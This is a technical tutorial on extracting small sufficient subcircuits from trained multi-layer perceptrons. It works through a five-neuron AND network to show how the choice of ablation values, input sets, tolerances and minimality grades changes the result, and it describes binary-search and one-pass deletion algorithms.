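# Extracting small sufficient subcircuits from trained multi-layer perceptrons

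## What it means for part of a network to be sufficient

A sufficient subcircuit is a part of a trained neural network that gives the same output as the whole network on a chosen set of inputs, even when the rest of the network is removed. Researchers look for such parts because trained networks are hard to understand. Training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs are right, but it doesn't show which numbers do which job. If a handful of neurons can do one job without the rest, a person may be able to work out how they do it.

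A sufficient set of neurons can be very small. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines what the language model Llama-3.1-8B predicts after the article "an", where the next word should start with a vowel sound. The researchers set all but ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in six layers to zero. Six of the ten were the group under study, and the other four were kept on because they rank among the most influential neurons on more than a fifth of all prompts. The predictions barely changed, with a median KL divergence of 0.053 (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is 0 when they match). The model's other layers and its attention mechanism were still running, so the six neurons suffice for the MLPs' contribution in those layers, but not for the whole prediction.

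### Networks and subcircuits

The neurons in that experiment sit in multi-layer perceptrons. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is one of the simplest neural networks: a stack of layers, each of which is a list of neurons, each of which holds one number. To get its number, a neuron multiplies every number in the previous layer by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function. The usual function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. For a whole layer at once,

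h_i = ReLU(W_i h_(i-1) + b_i)

where h_0 is the input, h_i is the list of values in layer i, W_i is the table of weights leading into that layer and b_i is its list of biases. The last layer normally swaps ReLU for something that suits the task. For a yes-or-no answer it can be a step: output 1 if the final score is above 0, otherwise 0.

MLPs work as complete networks, and they also make up a large share of the transformers behind today's language models. Partly for that reason, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) started their formal theory with MLPs in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They treat a circuit as a subset of the network's neurons and the connections among them. "Subcircuit" means the same thing but stresses that it is part of a larger network. Its weights and biases keep their trained values.

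The simplest way to remove a neuron is to set its value to 0, so that it adds nothing to any later sum. Its average value or its value on another input can be used instead, and the choice can change the result. A subcircuit C is then sufficient for a network M on an input x when C(x) = M(x), whether or not M(x) is correct.

Subcircuits normally keep all input and output neurons, because without them they could not receive the same input or give an answer to compare. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026), which looks for sufficient sets of neurons in simulations of the fly nervous system, applies the same rule to stimulated neurons and motor neurons, because otherwise a search could succeed by "deleting the task". A subcircuit can therefore be identified by its hidden neurons alone, the ones between input and output.

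### A network small enough to check by hand

Take an MLP with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It has five hidden neurons:

- a = b = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
- c = d = ReLU(x1)
- e = ReLU(x2 - 2)

In the example network, the output neuron computes the score z = a + b + 3c - 3d + 5e - 0.5 and outputs 1 if z is above 0, otherwise 0. The network can receive only four different inputs.

| x1, x2 | a | b | c | d | e | z | Output |
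|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | -0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

The network computes AND, so it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Neurons a and b are duplicates that each detect this case. Neurons c and d both copy x1, and their contributions cancel because their weights in the score are 3 and -3. Neuron e is never active because x2 never exceeds 2.

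If we keep only a and set the other four to 0, the score becomes z = a - 0.5. On the three inputs where a is 0, the score is -0.5 and the output is 0. On (1,1), the score is 0.5 and the output is 1. These outputs match the full network's on all four inputs, but the score on (1,1) has dropped from 1.5 to 0.5. So {a} is sufficient if we compare outputs, but may not be under a stricter comparison of scores.

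Adding a neuron to the sufficient subcircuit {a} can make it insufficient. If we keep a and c, the score is z = a + 3c - 0.5, which is 2.5 on the input (1,0), so the subcircuit outputs 1 while the full network outputs 0. This happens because d cancels c in the full network but is missing from {a, c}. Adding d gives {a, c, d}, which is sufficient.

| x1, x2 | Whole network | {a} | {a, c} | No hidden neurons |
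|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | -0.5, gives 0 | -0.5, gives 0 | -0.5, gives 0 | -0.5, gives 0 |
| 0, 1 | -0.5, gives 0 | -0.5, gives 0 | -0.5, gives 0 | -0.5, gives 0 |
| 1, 0 | -0.5, gives 0 | -0.5, gives 0 | 2.5, gives 1 | -0.5, gives 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.5, gives 1 | 0.5, gives 1 | 3.5, gives 1 | -0.5, gives 0 |

Five hidden neurons allow 32 subcircuits, and 12 of them match the network on all four inputs. A network can therefore have several sufficient subcircuits. Even the smallest may not be unique, since {a} and {b} are both sufficient here and equally small.

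### One input or every input

The circuit {a, c} fails on only one input, so testing it only on (1,1) would have missed the failure. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit local if it matches the network on a restricted set of inputs and global if it matches on every possible input. In these terms, {a} is globally sufficient, while {a, c} is locally sufficient on the three inputs where it matches the network.

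A subcircuit can be locally sufficient, meaning sufficient on one particular input, and still explain very little about the function the network computes. The empty subcircuit, which has no hidden neurons, suffices on each of (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), because the output neuron's bias of -0.5 is enough to give 0. On (1,1) the subcircuit {c} suffices with a score of 2.5, but c does not depend on x2, so {c} does not explain AND any more than the empty subcircuit does.

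Published work guards against this by checking what happens when the candidate is removed too. Shilov and colleagues zeroed their six neurons along with the rest of the six layers, leaving only the four that are always on. The median divergence rose from 0.053 to 3.15, so the six neurons were contributing something that the remaining parts could not. Mahdavi and colleagues ran a similar check on two fly models and got opposite results. In a model of the ventral nerve cord, the fly's rough counterpart of a spinal cord, the protected input and output neurons alone lost just 0.051 on a task score that runs from 0 to 1, so finding a small sufficient circuit there would have shown almost nothing. In a model of the whole central nervous system, the input and output neurons alone lost 0.746 and failed on every run.

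A real network usually has far too many possible inputs to try one by one, and its input space may be continuous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) requires the subcircuit to stay within a set tolerance of the network across entire regions, such as every point within a small distance of a given input. These regions cover more than a list of examples but less than the whole input space. The example network shows how strong this requirement can be. Suppose x1 and x2 could take any value between 0 and 1. At (0.7, 0.7), a and b both equal 0.4, so the network's score is 0.3 and its output is 1. The subcircuit {a} has a score of -0.1 and outputs 0. Matching the network over the whole square requires both duplicates, {a, b}.

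### What a small one is good for

Adolfi and colleagues list several uses for sufficient subcircuits. The smallest one is the shortest description the network contains of the behaviour. It can be run in isolation to predict the network's output on the inputs where sufficiency holds. If it has no spare neurons, removing any neuron makes it insufficient, so each one is a place to intervene.

Researchers prefer smaller circuits partly out of habit, and Hadad and colleagues describe the preference as a common convention in the literature. There is also a decent argument for it, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made about a vision network in *Zoom In*. Statements about a whole network are hard to get right, whereas someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change, and can be proved wrong. But neuron count is an imperfect measure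 of how easy a circuit is to understand. One neuron in the same vision network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, a reader has 25 possible connections to disentangle, even if the circuit has few neurons.

The use in intervention needs more care, because sufficiency and necessity are different properties. Removing a from the subcircuit {a} makes it output 0 on every input, but removing a from the intact example network changes nothing, since b does the same job. Conversely, neuron d is not in {a}, yet removing it from the intact network raises the score on (1,0) to 2.5 and flips the output. Disabling AND for certain requires removing a necessary circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues define as a set that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. Here that set is {a, b}, because every subcircuit that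 computes AND contains at least one of the two.

The six neurons for "an" behave in much the same way. Shilov and colleagues found that removing any one of them does almost no damage, while removing all six from the otherwise intact model gives a median divergence of 4.99. They compare the group to redundant voting. So we cannot tell from a list of neurons that suffice together which of them the full network can do without.

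Two other kinds of result look like sufficient subcircuits. The first is a pruned network. Engineers prune networks to save storage, memory and energy, and *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes the usual procedure: train the network, remove weights, retrain what is left, and repeat if desired. Retraining can change the remaining weights. An engineer could delete b from the example network and let retraining double the weight on a, which would restore the score of 1.5 on (1,1). The smaller network would work well for AND, but it would contain a weight of 2 that the original never had, so studying it would no longer be studying the original.

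The word "sufficient" can also describe input features in explanations of single decisions. *FAME* (2026) looks for a subset of input features which, held at their actual values, guarantee the network's decision however the remaining features vary within an allowed range. On the input (1,0), x2 being 0 guarantees that the example network outputs 0, whatever x1 is. This explanation identifies the part of the input that settled the decision, but it leaves all five hidden neurons in place and doesn't show what any of them did.

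### Where the idea came from

Removing neurons from trained networks is almost as old as training them with backpropagation, the standard method for computing how each weight affects the error. According to *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sietsma removed neurons in 1988 if they had little effect on the output or duplicated other neurons. In the example network, these criteria would remove e and either a or b.

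Understanding networks was an early and explicit aim of pruning. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky complained that anyone who looks inside a network sees "a big pile of goo", and proposed removing the least relevant units until a simple rule became visible. One of their test networks had to output 1 when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four of its inputs were off. One hidden neuron learned the rule and another learned the exception. They pointed out that removing the exception neuron would leave a network that was easy to describe in a phrase and right on 15 of 16 inputs. They were willing to accept the one error, which global sufficiency forbids. They also retrained after each removal, so their pruned networks were not subcircuits in the sense used here. However, they noticed with some surprise that a network often still met its performance criterion after losing a hidden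 neuron, without further training.

Work in the following years focused on size and accuracy. Optimal Brain Damage, published by LeCun and colleagues in 1990, used second derivatives of the error to choose which weights to delete. *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* reports that the method reduced the number of parameters in a strong network of the time by a factor of four and slightly improved its accuracy. Optimal Brain Surgeon followed in the early 1990s with a more exact version of the calculation.

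The current use of the word "circuit" owes much to Olah and colleagues, who defined it as a subgraph of a network, consisting of a set of features, often single neurons, and the original weights between them. They traced by hand how a vision network builds curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors, and how it detects a dog's head from its parts. Their definition does not require a circuit to reproduce any of the network's behavior when it runs alone, so sufficiency has to be tested separately.

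Tracing circuits by hand is slow. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that several teams had been following the same routine. Each team picked a behaviour and a way to measure it, decided what counted as a component, then tested components one by one and discarded those that made little difference. The paper automates the testing. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the language model GPT-2 Small completes with a later year, the algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. This is good evidence that the algorithm does not pick up stray connections on this task, but weaker evidence that the 68 are everything the behaviour needs, because the manual circuit was the standard of comparison.

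The field already had several search methods but no agreed statement of the problem they were solving. Adolfi and colleagues gave one for MLPs in a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. In its basic local form, the input is a network M, an input vector x and a size limit u. The task is to return a subcircuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as M on x, or to report that none exists. The global form requires the subcircuit to match M on every possible input. Stating the problem this way lets mathematicians study its difficulty apart from any particular algorithm, and finding the smallest subcircuit turns out to be hard.

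## Choices to fix before searching

A network has no definite smallest sufficient subcircuit until four choices are made: which parts the search may remove, which inputs the subcircuit must handle, what value a removed part takes, and how closely the subcircuit's outputs must match the full network's. In the example network, changing only the value that removed neurons take increases the size of the smallest sufficient subcircuit from one neuron to four.

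### Which parts the search may remove

Neurons are the natural unit in an MLP because there are far fewer of them than connections, and each holds one number that a researcher can read and replace. A common objection is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and many neurons may jointly represent one concept. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's values as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *RelP* (2025), about 100 such features accounted for most of the ability of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to make verbs agree with their subjects, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

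Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, got a much better result for neurons on the same kind of task with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how much higher the model scored a verb form that agreed with the subject than one that did not. They picked neurons using 300 sentence pairs, tested them on 40 others, and held all other MLP neurons at their average values. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb form, and about 200 recovered almost all of the full model's score difference.

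Arora and colleagues got much of their improvement by changing where they took their measurements. An MLP layer inside a transformer computes its neurons' values and then mixes them through another weight matrix. Earlier comparisons had used the values after the mixing. Arora and colleagues used the values before it, and the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. They suggest that this works because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a significance that the mixed values lack. The hidden neurons of a plain MLP are already unmixed in this sense. In the count of 200, the same neuron at two positions in a sentence counts twice.

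*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, provides more evidence for neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran raised its loss (its error at predicting text) by only 2.9%. The paper also reports that most neurons have either a single role or one role that far outweighs the others, although some do have several. Because the neurons that survive differ from one run to the next, the experiment shows that few neurons matter on any one input, but not that a small fixed set would be enough for all inputs.

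Connections are a finer unit than neurons. The example network has 12 connections, and keeping neuron a means keeping the two that lead into it and the one that leads out. In a plain MLP each connection carries one weight, so cutting a connection has the same effect as setting its weight to 0. The choice between connections and weights matters only if a cut connection passes on a value other than 0, such as the average activation of the neuron it comes from.

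Circuit sizes measured in different units are not comparable. When Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and pruned the connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of the model's margin. The test must also use the same unit as the search. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that many studies select individual connections but then test the circuit with every outgoing connection of the selected components switched on. In their experiments, switching on these extra connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

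The most flexible unit is a direction in parameter space, meaning a pattern of changes to many weights at once. The five weights leading into the example network's output are (1, 1, 3, -3, 5), which we can write as a sum of three parts:

(1, 1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 3, -3, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 0, 5)

The middle part contributes 3c - 3d, which is 0 on every input. Removing the whole part or halving its contribution therefore changes nothing, whereas removing c without d flips an output. The last part also contributes nothing, because e is always 0. The first part alone therefore reproduces the score exactly, and c and d can now be removed together as a single part.

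Directions help most when a layer represents more features than it has neurons. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) trained a toy network to pass five input features through two hidden neurons. No choice of neurons could separate the five features, but their method found one direction for each, with a reconstruction error of 19%.

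*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to a language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits each weight matrix into simple parts that add up to the original, and trains the parts so that few are needed on any given input. The unneeded parts must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, including combinations that an adversary picks to do the most damage.

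The drawback of directions is that they have to be learned in a separate training run, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes three methods that define the parts in different ways. The result is also not strictly a subcircuit, since it can keep a fraction of a weight. For an MLP of moderate size, neurons are the sensible default. Directions are worth the trouble when individual neurons mix functions too heavily to separate.

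### Which inputs the subcircuit must handle

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines a task by a distribution of prompts, a rule that gives the correct answer to each, and a measure of success. The choice of inputs determines which behaviour the search targets. Suppose we test the example network only on (0,0) and (1,1), one input for each answer. With the removed neurons set to 0, {c} passes, scoring -0.5 and 2.5. But c only copies x1, which equals AND on both inputs. Adding (1,0) makes {c} fail, because it outputs 1 where AND is 0. A good set therefore includes inputs on which the intended behaviour and simpler alternatives disagree.

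A search can find different circuits for the same task when the inputs differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five Pythia language models on copying sequences, where a model that has seen A B C D and later sees A B C should produce D. They drew the tokens from four bands, grouped by frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control, and ran the search three times for each model and token set. The 75 resulting circuits differed from band to band, and those for rare tokens were larger.

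The differences meant little, because connections found for one band also worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different lists. Two lists of parts can therefore differ even when the network uses one mechanism, and testing each circuit on the other's inputs is the way to check whether the mechanisms differ.

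A second set of inputs, not used in the search, shows how far the result extends. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used sentences like "The key to the cabinet" to find a subject-verb agreement circuit in pythia-1b, made up of 18 neurons and one attention head (a component that moves information between words). The circuit's sufficiency score was 83% on new sentences of that form and 82% on natural sentences from Wikipedia, but the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb.

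Hadad and colleagues warn that when the set of inputs is a region around each example, a region that is too small makes the circuits trivial, and one that is too large includes inputs that no one would ever give the network.

### What value a removed neuron takes

With removed neurons set to 0, {a} and {b} are each sufficient in the example network. The other single neurons fail because {c} outputs 1 on (1,0) and {d} and {e} never output 1. The empty subcircuit also never outputs 1. The smallest sufficient subcircuits are therefore {a} and {b}, with one neuron each.

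*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects to using zeros because there is no reason to expect 0 to be a neutral value for the network. If a neuron normally stays near 5, setting it to 0 may have a drastic effect on the neurons that take it as input. This problem doesn't arise in the example network, because every hidden neuron is 0 on the input (0,0).

Many researchers use each neuron's average instead. Over the four inputs, a and b average 0.25, c and d average 0.5, and e averages 0. Keeping only a then gives

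z = a + 0.25 + 1.5 - 1.5 + 0 - 0.5 = a - 0.25

which is -0.25 on the three inputs where a is 0, and 0.75 on (1,1). The decisions are right, and {b} works in the same way. The empty subcircuit has a score of exactly 0 everywhere, so it outputs 0 and fails on (1,1). Of the other single neurons, {c} fails on (1,0), {d} fails on (0,0) and {e} fails on (1,1). The minimum is again {a} or {b}.

An average can be a value that the neuron never takes, as 0.25 is for b. It also depends on which inputs are averaged. If more than half of them were (1,1), the average of b would exceed 0.5, and {a} would output 1 on every input. A description of "mean removal" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs used to compute the mean.

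How much the rule for replacing neuron values matters depends on the claim. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct uses separate neurons for separate kinds of task, and the finding held whether neurons were set to zero, to their means or to their values from another input. In two of the domains, setting the most relevant 0.1% of neurons to their means lowered accuracy by 6.2 and 8.0 percentage points inside the domain and by 0.6 points outside it.

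Small circuits are more sensitive to the choice of values for removed connections. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits by giving removed connections their values from an altered prompt. When mean values were used instead, a 512-connection circuit for one task kept an accuracy of 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B, but a circuit of the same size for the same task in Llama-3.2-3B fell to 0.00. This greater sensitivity makes sense because *Circuit Condensation* removed nearly all of each model, while the first study removed a tiny fraction.

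#### Constants chosen to do the least damage

Replacing a neuron's value deletes whatever information it carried about the input. It may also insert false information by giving later layers a value that points to a different input, or to no possible input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second kind of damage spoofing. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replaced each removed component's value with the constant that minimises the average loss, using the full model's own predictions as the target.

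No other rule that ignores the current input can do better on this measure. A random replacement's average loss is the average of the losses from the constants it might pick, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. For the median component on one task in GPT-2 Small, the loss with the best constant was 11.1% of the loss with zeros and 33.0% of the loss with means. By Li and Janson's argument, most of the damage measured with the older rules was spoofing.

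The objection is that a fitted constant can help the subcircuit by acting as a new bias that the trained network never had. A constant v passing through a weight w adds wv to every later sum, exactly as a change of bias would. For example, {a, c} fails with zeros and with means because d is missing. If d is fixed at 1 and the other removed neurons at 0, the score is z = a + 3c - 3.5, which is -3.5 on (0,0) and (0,1), -0.5 on (1,0) and 0.5 on (1,1), so all the decisions are correct. The minimum size is still one here, because some neuron has to detect AND and only a and b do.

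#### Values from another input

A removed neuron can also take the value it has on a different input, which is at least a value the neuron really produces. Researchers either draw the different input at random or design a partner for each original input, such as the same sentence with a different name. Li and Janson object that designed partners take human ingenuity to construct, may not exist for a broad behaviour, and share so much with the original that they can leak information about it.

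Let x be the current input and x' the other one. Keeping only a gives

z = a(x) + b(x') + 3c(x') - 3d(x') + 5e(x') - 0.5 = a(x) + b(x') - 0.5

because c and d still cancel when both come from x'. Of the 16 possible pairs, 13 give the right decision. The three failures occur when x' is (1,1) and x is not, since b then contributes a 1 that does not belong. A test that draws x' at random and reports average accuracy would give {a} about 81%. A test that always uses (0,0) as x' is the same as setting removed neurons to 0, and {a} passes it.

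If the decision must be right for every x', the minimum is {a, b}. Keeping both gives z = a(x) + b(x) - 0.5, the full network's score. To see that b is indispensable, suppose a sufficient subcircuit leaves it out:

- If the subcircuit keeps both c and d or neither, they cancel. With x = (0,0) and x' = (1,1), the score is at least 0.5, so the output is wrongly 1.
- If it keeps c but not d, then x = (1,0) and x' = (0,0) give a score of 2.5, which is wrong.
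- If it keeps d but not c, then x = (0,0) and x' = (1,0) also give 2.5.

The same argument applies to a, so every sufficient subcircuit contains both.

Yao and colleagues measure sufficiency by running the model on one sentence, swapping in the circuit's values from another, and measuring how far the output moves towards the other sentence's output. In a network with one hidden layer, this is the same operation as above with the roles of the two inputs exchanged. The example network scores 1.5 on (1,1) and -0.5 on (1,0). If we run it on (1,1) but swap in the value of a from (1,0), the score falls to 0.5, which is half of the way, so {a} is 50% sufficient on this measure and {a, b} is 100% sufficient.

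#### Every value reachable over a region

Hadad and colleagues turn the requirement "for every x'" into a definition that covers continuous regions. A subcircuit C is patching-robust over a region Z, with tolerance δ, if for each test input x and every x' in Z,

|C(x, with removed neurons at their values on x') - M(x)| ≤ δ

where M is the full network, and the bars stand for a suitable distance if there are several outputs. They use a verification program to certify the bound.

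All removed neurons share one x' in this definition. A stricter version lets each of them independently take any value it can reach. In the example network a, b, c and d can each be 0 or 1, while e can only be 0. Now {a, b} fails, because c can be 1 while d is 0, which gives a score of 2.5 on (0,0). Each of the four neurons turns out to be indispensable:

- Without a or without b, set the missing one to 1 on the input (0,0). The score is 0.5.
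- Without c, set it to 1 on (0,0). The score is 2.5.
- Without d, set it to 0 on (1,0). The score is 2.5.

All these outputs should be 0. Removing more neurons cannot make the subcircuit sufficient, because the additional removed neurons may take the values they would have had anyway. Only e can be removed, so the minimum subcircuit is {a, b, c, d}.

| Value of removed neurons | Smallest sufficient subcircuit | Hidden neurons |
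|---|---|---|
| 0 | {a} or {b} | 1 |
| Mean over the four inputs | {a} or {b} | 1 |
| Best constants | {a} or {b} | 1 |
| All from one other input, whichever it is | {a, b} | 2 |
| Each independently, any reachable value | {a, b, c, d} | 4 |

Under the independent version, adding neurons to a passing subcircuit can never make it fail, which helps when searching by deletion. But this version rejects {a, b} because of a state, c = 1 with d = 0, that never occurs in the intact network. The shared version also uses such a state when it rejects {a} by combining a = 0 with b = 1. These strict tests are useful to someone who wants a subcircuit that holds up whatever the rest of the network does, but {a} or {a, b} may be more informative to someone describing what the network normally does.

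A robust rule doesn't always produce larger circuits than replacing removed neurons with zeros. On a small MLP that reads handwritten digits, with 31 neurons that could be removed, Hadad and colleagues found circuits averaging 20.0 neurons with zeros, 19.2 with means and 17.0 with the robust rule. Only 58% of the circuits found with zeros and 56% of those found with means were patching-robust. The region allowed for x' probably explains the smaller circuits. If x' stays close to x, removed neurons stay close to their original values, which can disturb the network less than zeros. In the extreme case where the region contains only x, removing neurons changes nothing, so the empty subcircuit passes.

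### How close the outputs must be

The loosest common criterion requires only that the subcircuit make the same decision as the full network, and {a} meets it when the removed neurons are set to 0. Matching the score z exactly requires both a and b, because {a} alone gives a score that is 1 too low on (1,1), and nothing in the network except its duplicate b can supply the missing 1.

A tolerance δ on the difference in scores lies between these two. The subcircuit {a} passes with zeros once δ reaches 1, and with means once δ reaches 0.75, since using means leaves its scores off by 0.25 on three inputs and by 0.75 on (1,1). The choice of δ should also take into account the network's margin, which is how close the score z gets to the threshold. Here z is never closer than 0.5, so any δ up to 0.5 guarantees the same decisions. At δ = 2, even the empty subcircuit passes with zeros, although it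 gets (1,1) wrong.

When a network has several output classes, the result of the test can depend on which scores it compares. For classification, Hadad and colleagues bound only the difference between the subcircuit's and the full network's scores for the correct class. In a network that classifies the ten digits, the other nine scores can still change, so a subcircuit could pass and predict a different digit.

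Arora and colleagues report a proportion instead. They subtract the score margin with every candidate neuron removed from both the circuit's margin and the full model's margin, then divide the circuit's result by the full model's. A value well above 100% is as much a mismatch as one well below it. Applying this formula to z with zeros gives {a} 50%, even though it makes every decision correctly. The faulty {a, c} gets 350% because its scores overshoot on (1,0) and (1,1).

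KL divergence suits networks that output probabilities. If we convert the example network's scores to probabilities with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(-z)), the full network gives the answer 1 a probability of 0.82 on (1,1), and {a} gives it 0.62. The divergence is 0.09 on that input and 0 on the other three, an average of 0.023. The empty subcircuit, which never outputs 1, has a divergence of 0.41 on (1,1), but its average is only 0.10 because its divergence on the other three inputs is also 0. It would pass a limit of 0.15 on the average but fail the same limit on the worst input.

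### A specification checklist

These entries are enough for someone else to repeat a search and compare sizes. The right-hand column gives the version for which {a} and {b} are the smallest answers.

| What to state | Example network |
|---|---|
| Unit, and which units the search may remove | Neurons; the five hidden ones |
| Inputs for the search, and any held back for testing | All four inputs; none held back |
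| Removal rule, with the inputs or region behind it | Zero; no reference inputs needed |
| What the subcircuit must match | The full network's output, right or wrong |
| Criterion and tolerance | Same decision; no errors allowed |
| Average or worst case | Every input must pass |

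## Searching by deletion

A complete specification gives us a faithfulness test, a procedure that passes or fails any candidate subcircuit. In principle we could test every subcircuit and keep the smallest one that passes. The example network has only 32 subcircuits, but a network with 31 removable neurons has more than two billion. The usual shortcut is to start from the whole network, which always passes because it matches itself, and delete neurons as long as the remaining subcircuit still passes. The size of the result depends on which deletions the search tries.

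### Four grades of minimality

A breaking point is a neuron in a sufficient subcircuit whose removal makes the subcircuit fail the test. Hadad and colleagues use this idea to define four grades of minimality, the weakest of which comes from Adolfi and colleagues. A sufficient subcircuit is

- quasi-minimal if it has at least one known breaking point,
- locally minimal if every one of its neurons is a breaking point,
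- subset-minimal if no smaller sufficient subcircuit lies inside it,
- minimum if no sufficient subcircuit anywhere in the network has fewer neurons.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a toy network of six parts. It combines them with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The two copies of x1 cancel, as do the two copies of x1 XOR x2, so the whole network outputs x2. A removed part counts as 0, and a subcircuit passes if it outputs x2 on all four inputs.

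A subcircuit passes if it keeps v1 and either both or neither of the parts in each duplicate pair. It also passes if it drops v1 and keeps exactly one part from each pair, because x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) is also x2. Keeping or dropping v6 makes no difference, so 16 of the 64 possible subcircuits pass.

| Grade | Example | Subcircuits that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | all six parts | 16 |
| Quasi-minimal | {v1, v6} | 16 |
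| Locally minimal | {v1, v2, v3} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | {v2, v4} | 5 |
| Minimum | {v1} | 1 |

Removing v1 breaks the subcircuit {v1, v6}, but removing v6 does not. In {v1, v2, v3}, no single part can be removed without breaking the subcircuit, but v2 and v3 can be removed together. No part or combination of parts can be removed from {v2, v4}, but it has twice as many parts as {v1}. Hadad and colleagues illustrate the lowest grade with {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, but that subcircuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five parts changes the output.

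Every sufficient subcircuit of the XOR network has a breaking point, but this isn't true in general. In the example network with removed neurons set to 0, {a, b} is sufficient but has no breaking point, because either neuron is sufficient without the other. Of that network's 12 sufficient subcircuits, 10 are quasi-minimal, four are locally minimal, and two, {a} and {b}, are both subset-minimal and minimum.

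### Binary search along a removal order

A quasi-minimal subcircuit may be large, but Adolfi and colleagues point out that it still shows one place where an intervention will break it. Finding such a subcircuit also takes very little computation. Removing the n removable neurons one at a time, in some order, would give n + 1 subcircuits, from the whole network down to the empty one. Since the whole network passes, if the empty subcircuit fails, there must be a subcircuit in the sequence that passes while the next one fails. The neuron removed between those two is a breaking point.

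Binary search finds such a step without testing the whole sequence:

```
BINARY SEARCH
order the removable neurons r1, r2, ..., rn
if the empty subcircuit passes: return it
low = 0        (removing the first 0 neurons passes)
high = n       (removing the first n neurons fails)
while high - low > 1:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if removing r1 ... r_mid passes: low = mid
    otherwise: high = mid
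return the network without r1 ... r_low
       and the breaking point r_high
```

Throughout the search, the test passes with the first `low` neurons removed and fails with the first `high` removed, so there is always a switch from pass to failure between them, even if the results in between switch more than once. Each test halves the gap, so the loop needs about log2 n tests, which is at most five for 31 neurons and at most 17 for the 86,016 MLP neurons in the Llama experiment with "an".

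The check on the empty subcircuit is easy to forget. Adolfi and colleagues assume in their proof that the last subcircuit fails, because all neurons are gone. But searches normally keep the output neuron, and its bias alone may produce the right output. In the example network, the empty subcircuit passes if the only test input is (0,0). It is then the smallest sufficient subcircuit, and there is no breaking point to report. Hadad and colleagues require the empty subcircuit to fail before their version of the search begins. In their experiments, one search ended with an empty circuit that passed, and they left that case out of the results.

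Here is the sequence for the example network with removed neurons set to 0, all four inputs required, and the removal order e, d, c, a, b.

| Neurons removed | Subcircuit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {a, b, c, d, e} | pass |
| 1 | {a, b, c, d} | pass |
| 2 | {a, b, c} | fail |
| 3 | {a, b} | pass |
| 4 | {b} | pass |
| 5 | {} | fail |

After confirming that the empty subcircuit fails, the search tests removing two neurons, which fails, and then one, which passes. It returns {a, b, c, d}, with d as the breaking point. If we round the midpoint up instead, the search tests removing three neurons and then four. Both pass, so it returns {b}, with b as the breaking point. Both results are valid quasi-minimal subcircuits, though one is four times the size of the other. The sequence switches from pass to failure twice, and the rounding determines which switch the search finds.

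The order matters at least as much. The five neurons have 120 possible orders. The version that rounds down returns a single neuron for only 8 of these orders and the whole network for 36.

Sequences in real networks are also disorderly, though perhaps less often. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) ranks the components of transformers and looks for the smallest number of top-ranked components whose removal changes the model's prediction. On 11% to 28% of predictions, removing the top k components changed the prediction for some k, but removing the top k + 1 did not. Binary search still found the true minimum on 84% to 100% of predictions. Otherwise it overestimated the minimum, by as many as 25 components in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper's explanation for the reversals is that removing one more component also changes what the remaining ones compute, and later components can compensate for the loss.

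### One neuron at a time

A more thorough search tries each neuron separately:

```
ONE PASS
C = the whole network
for each removable neuron v, in order:
    if C without v passes: remove v from C
return C
```

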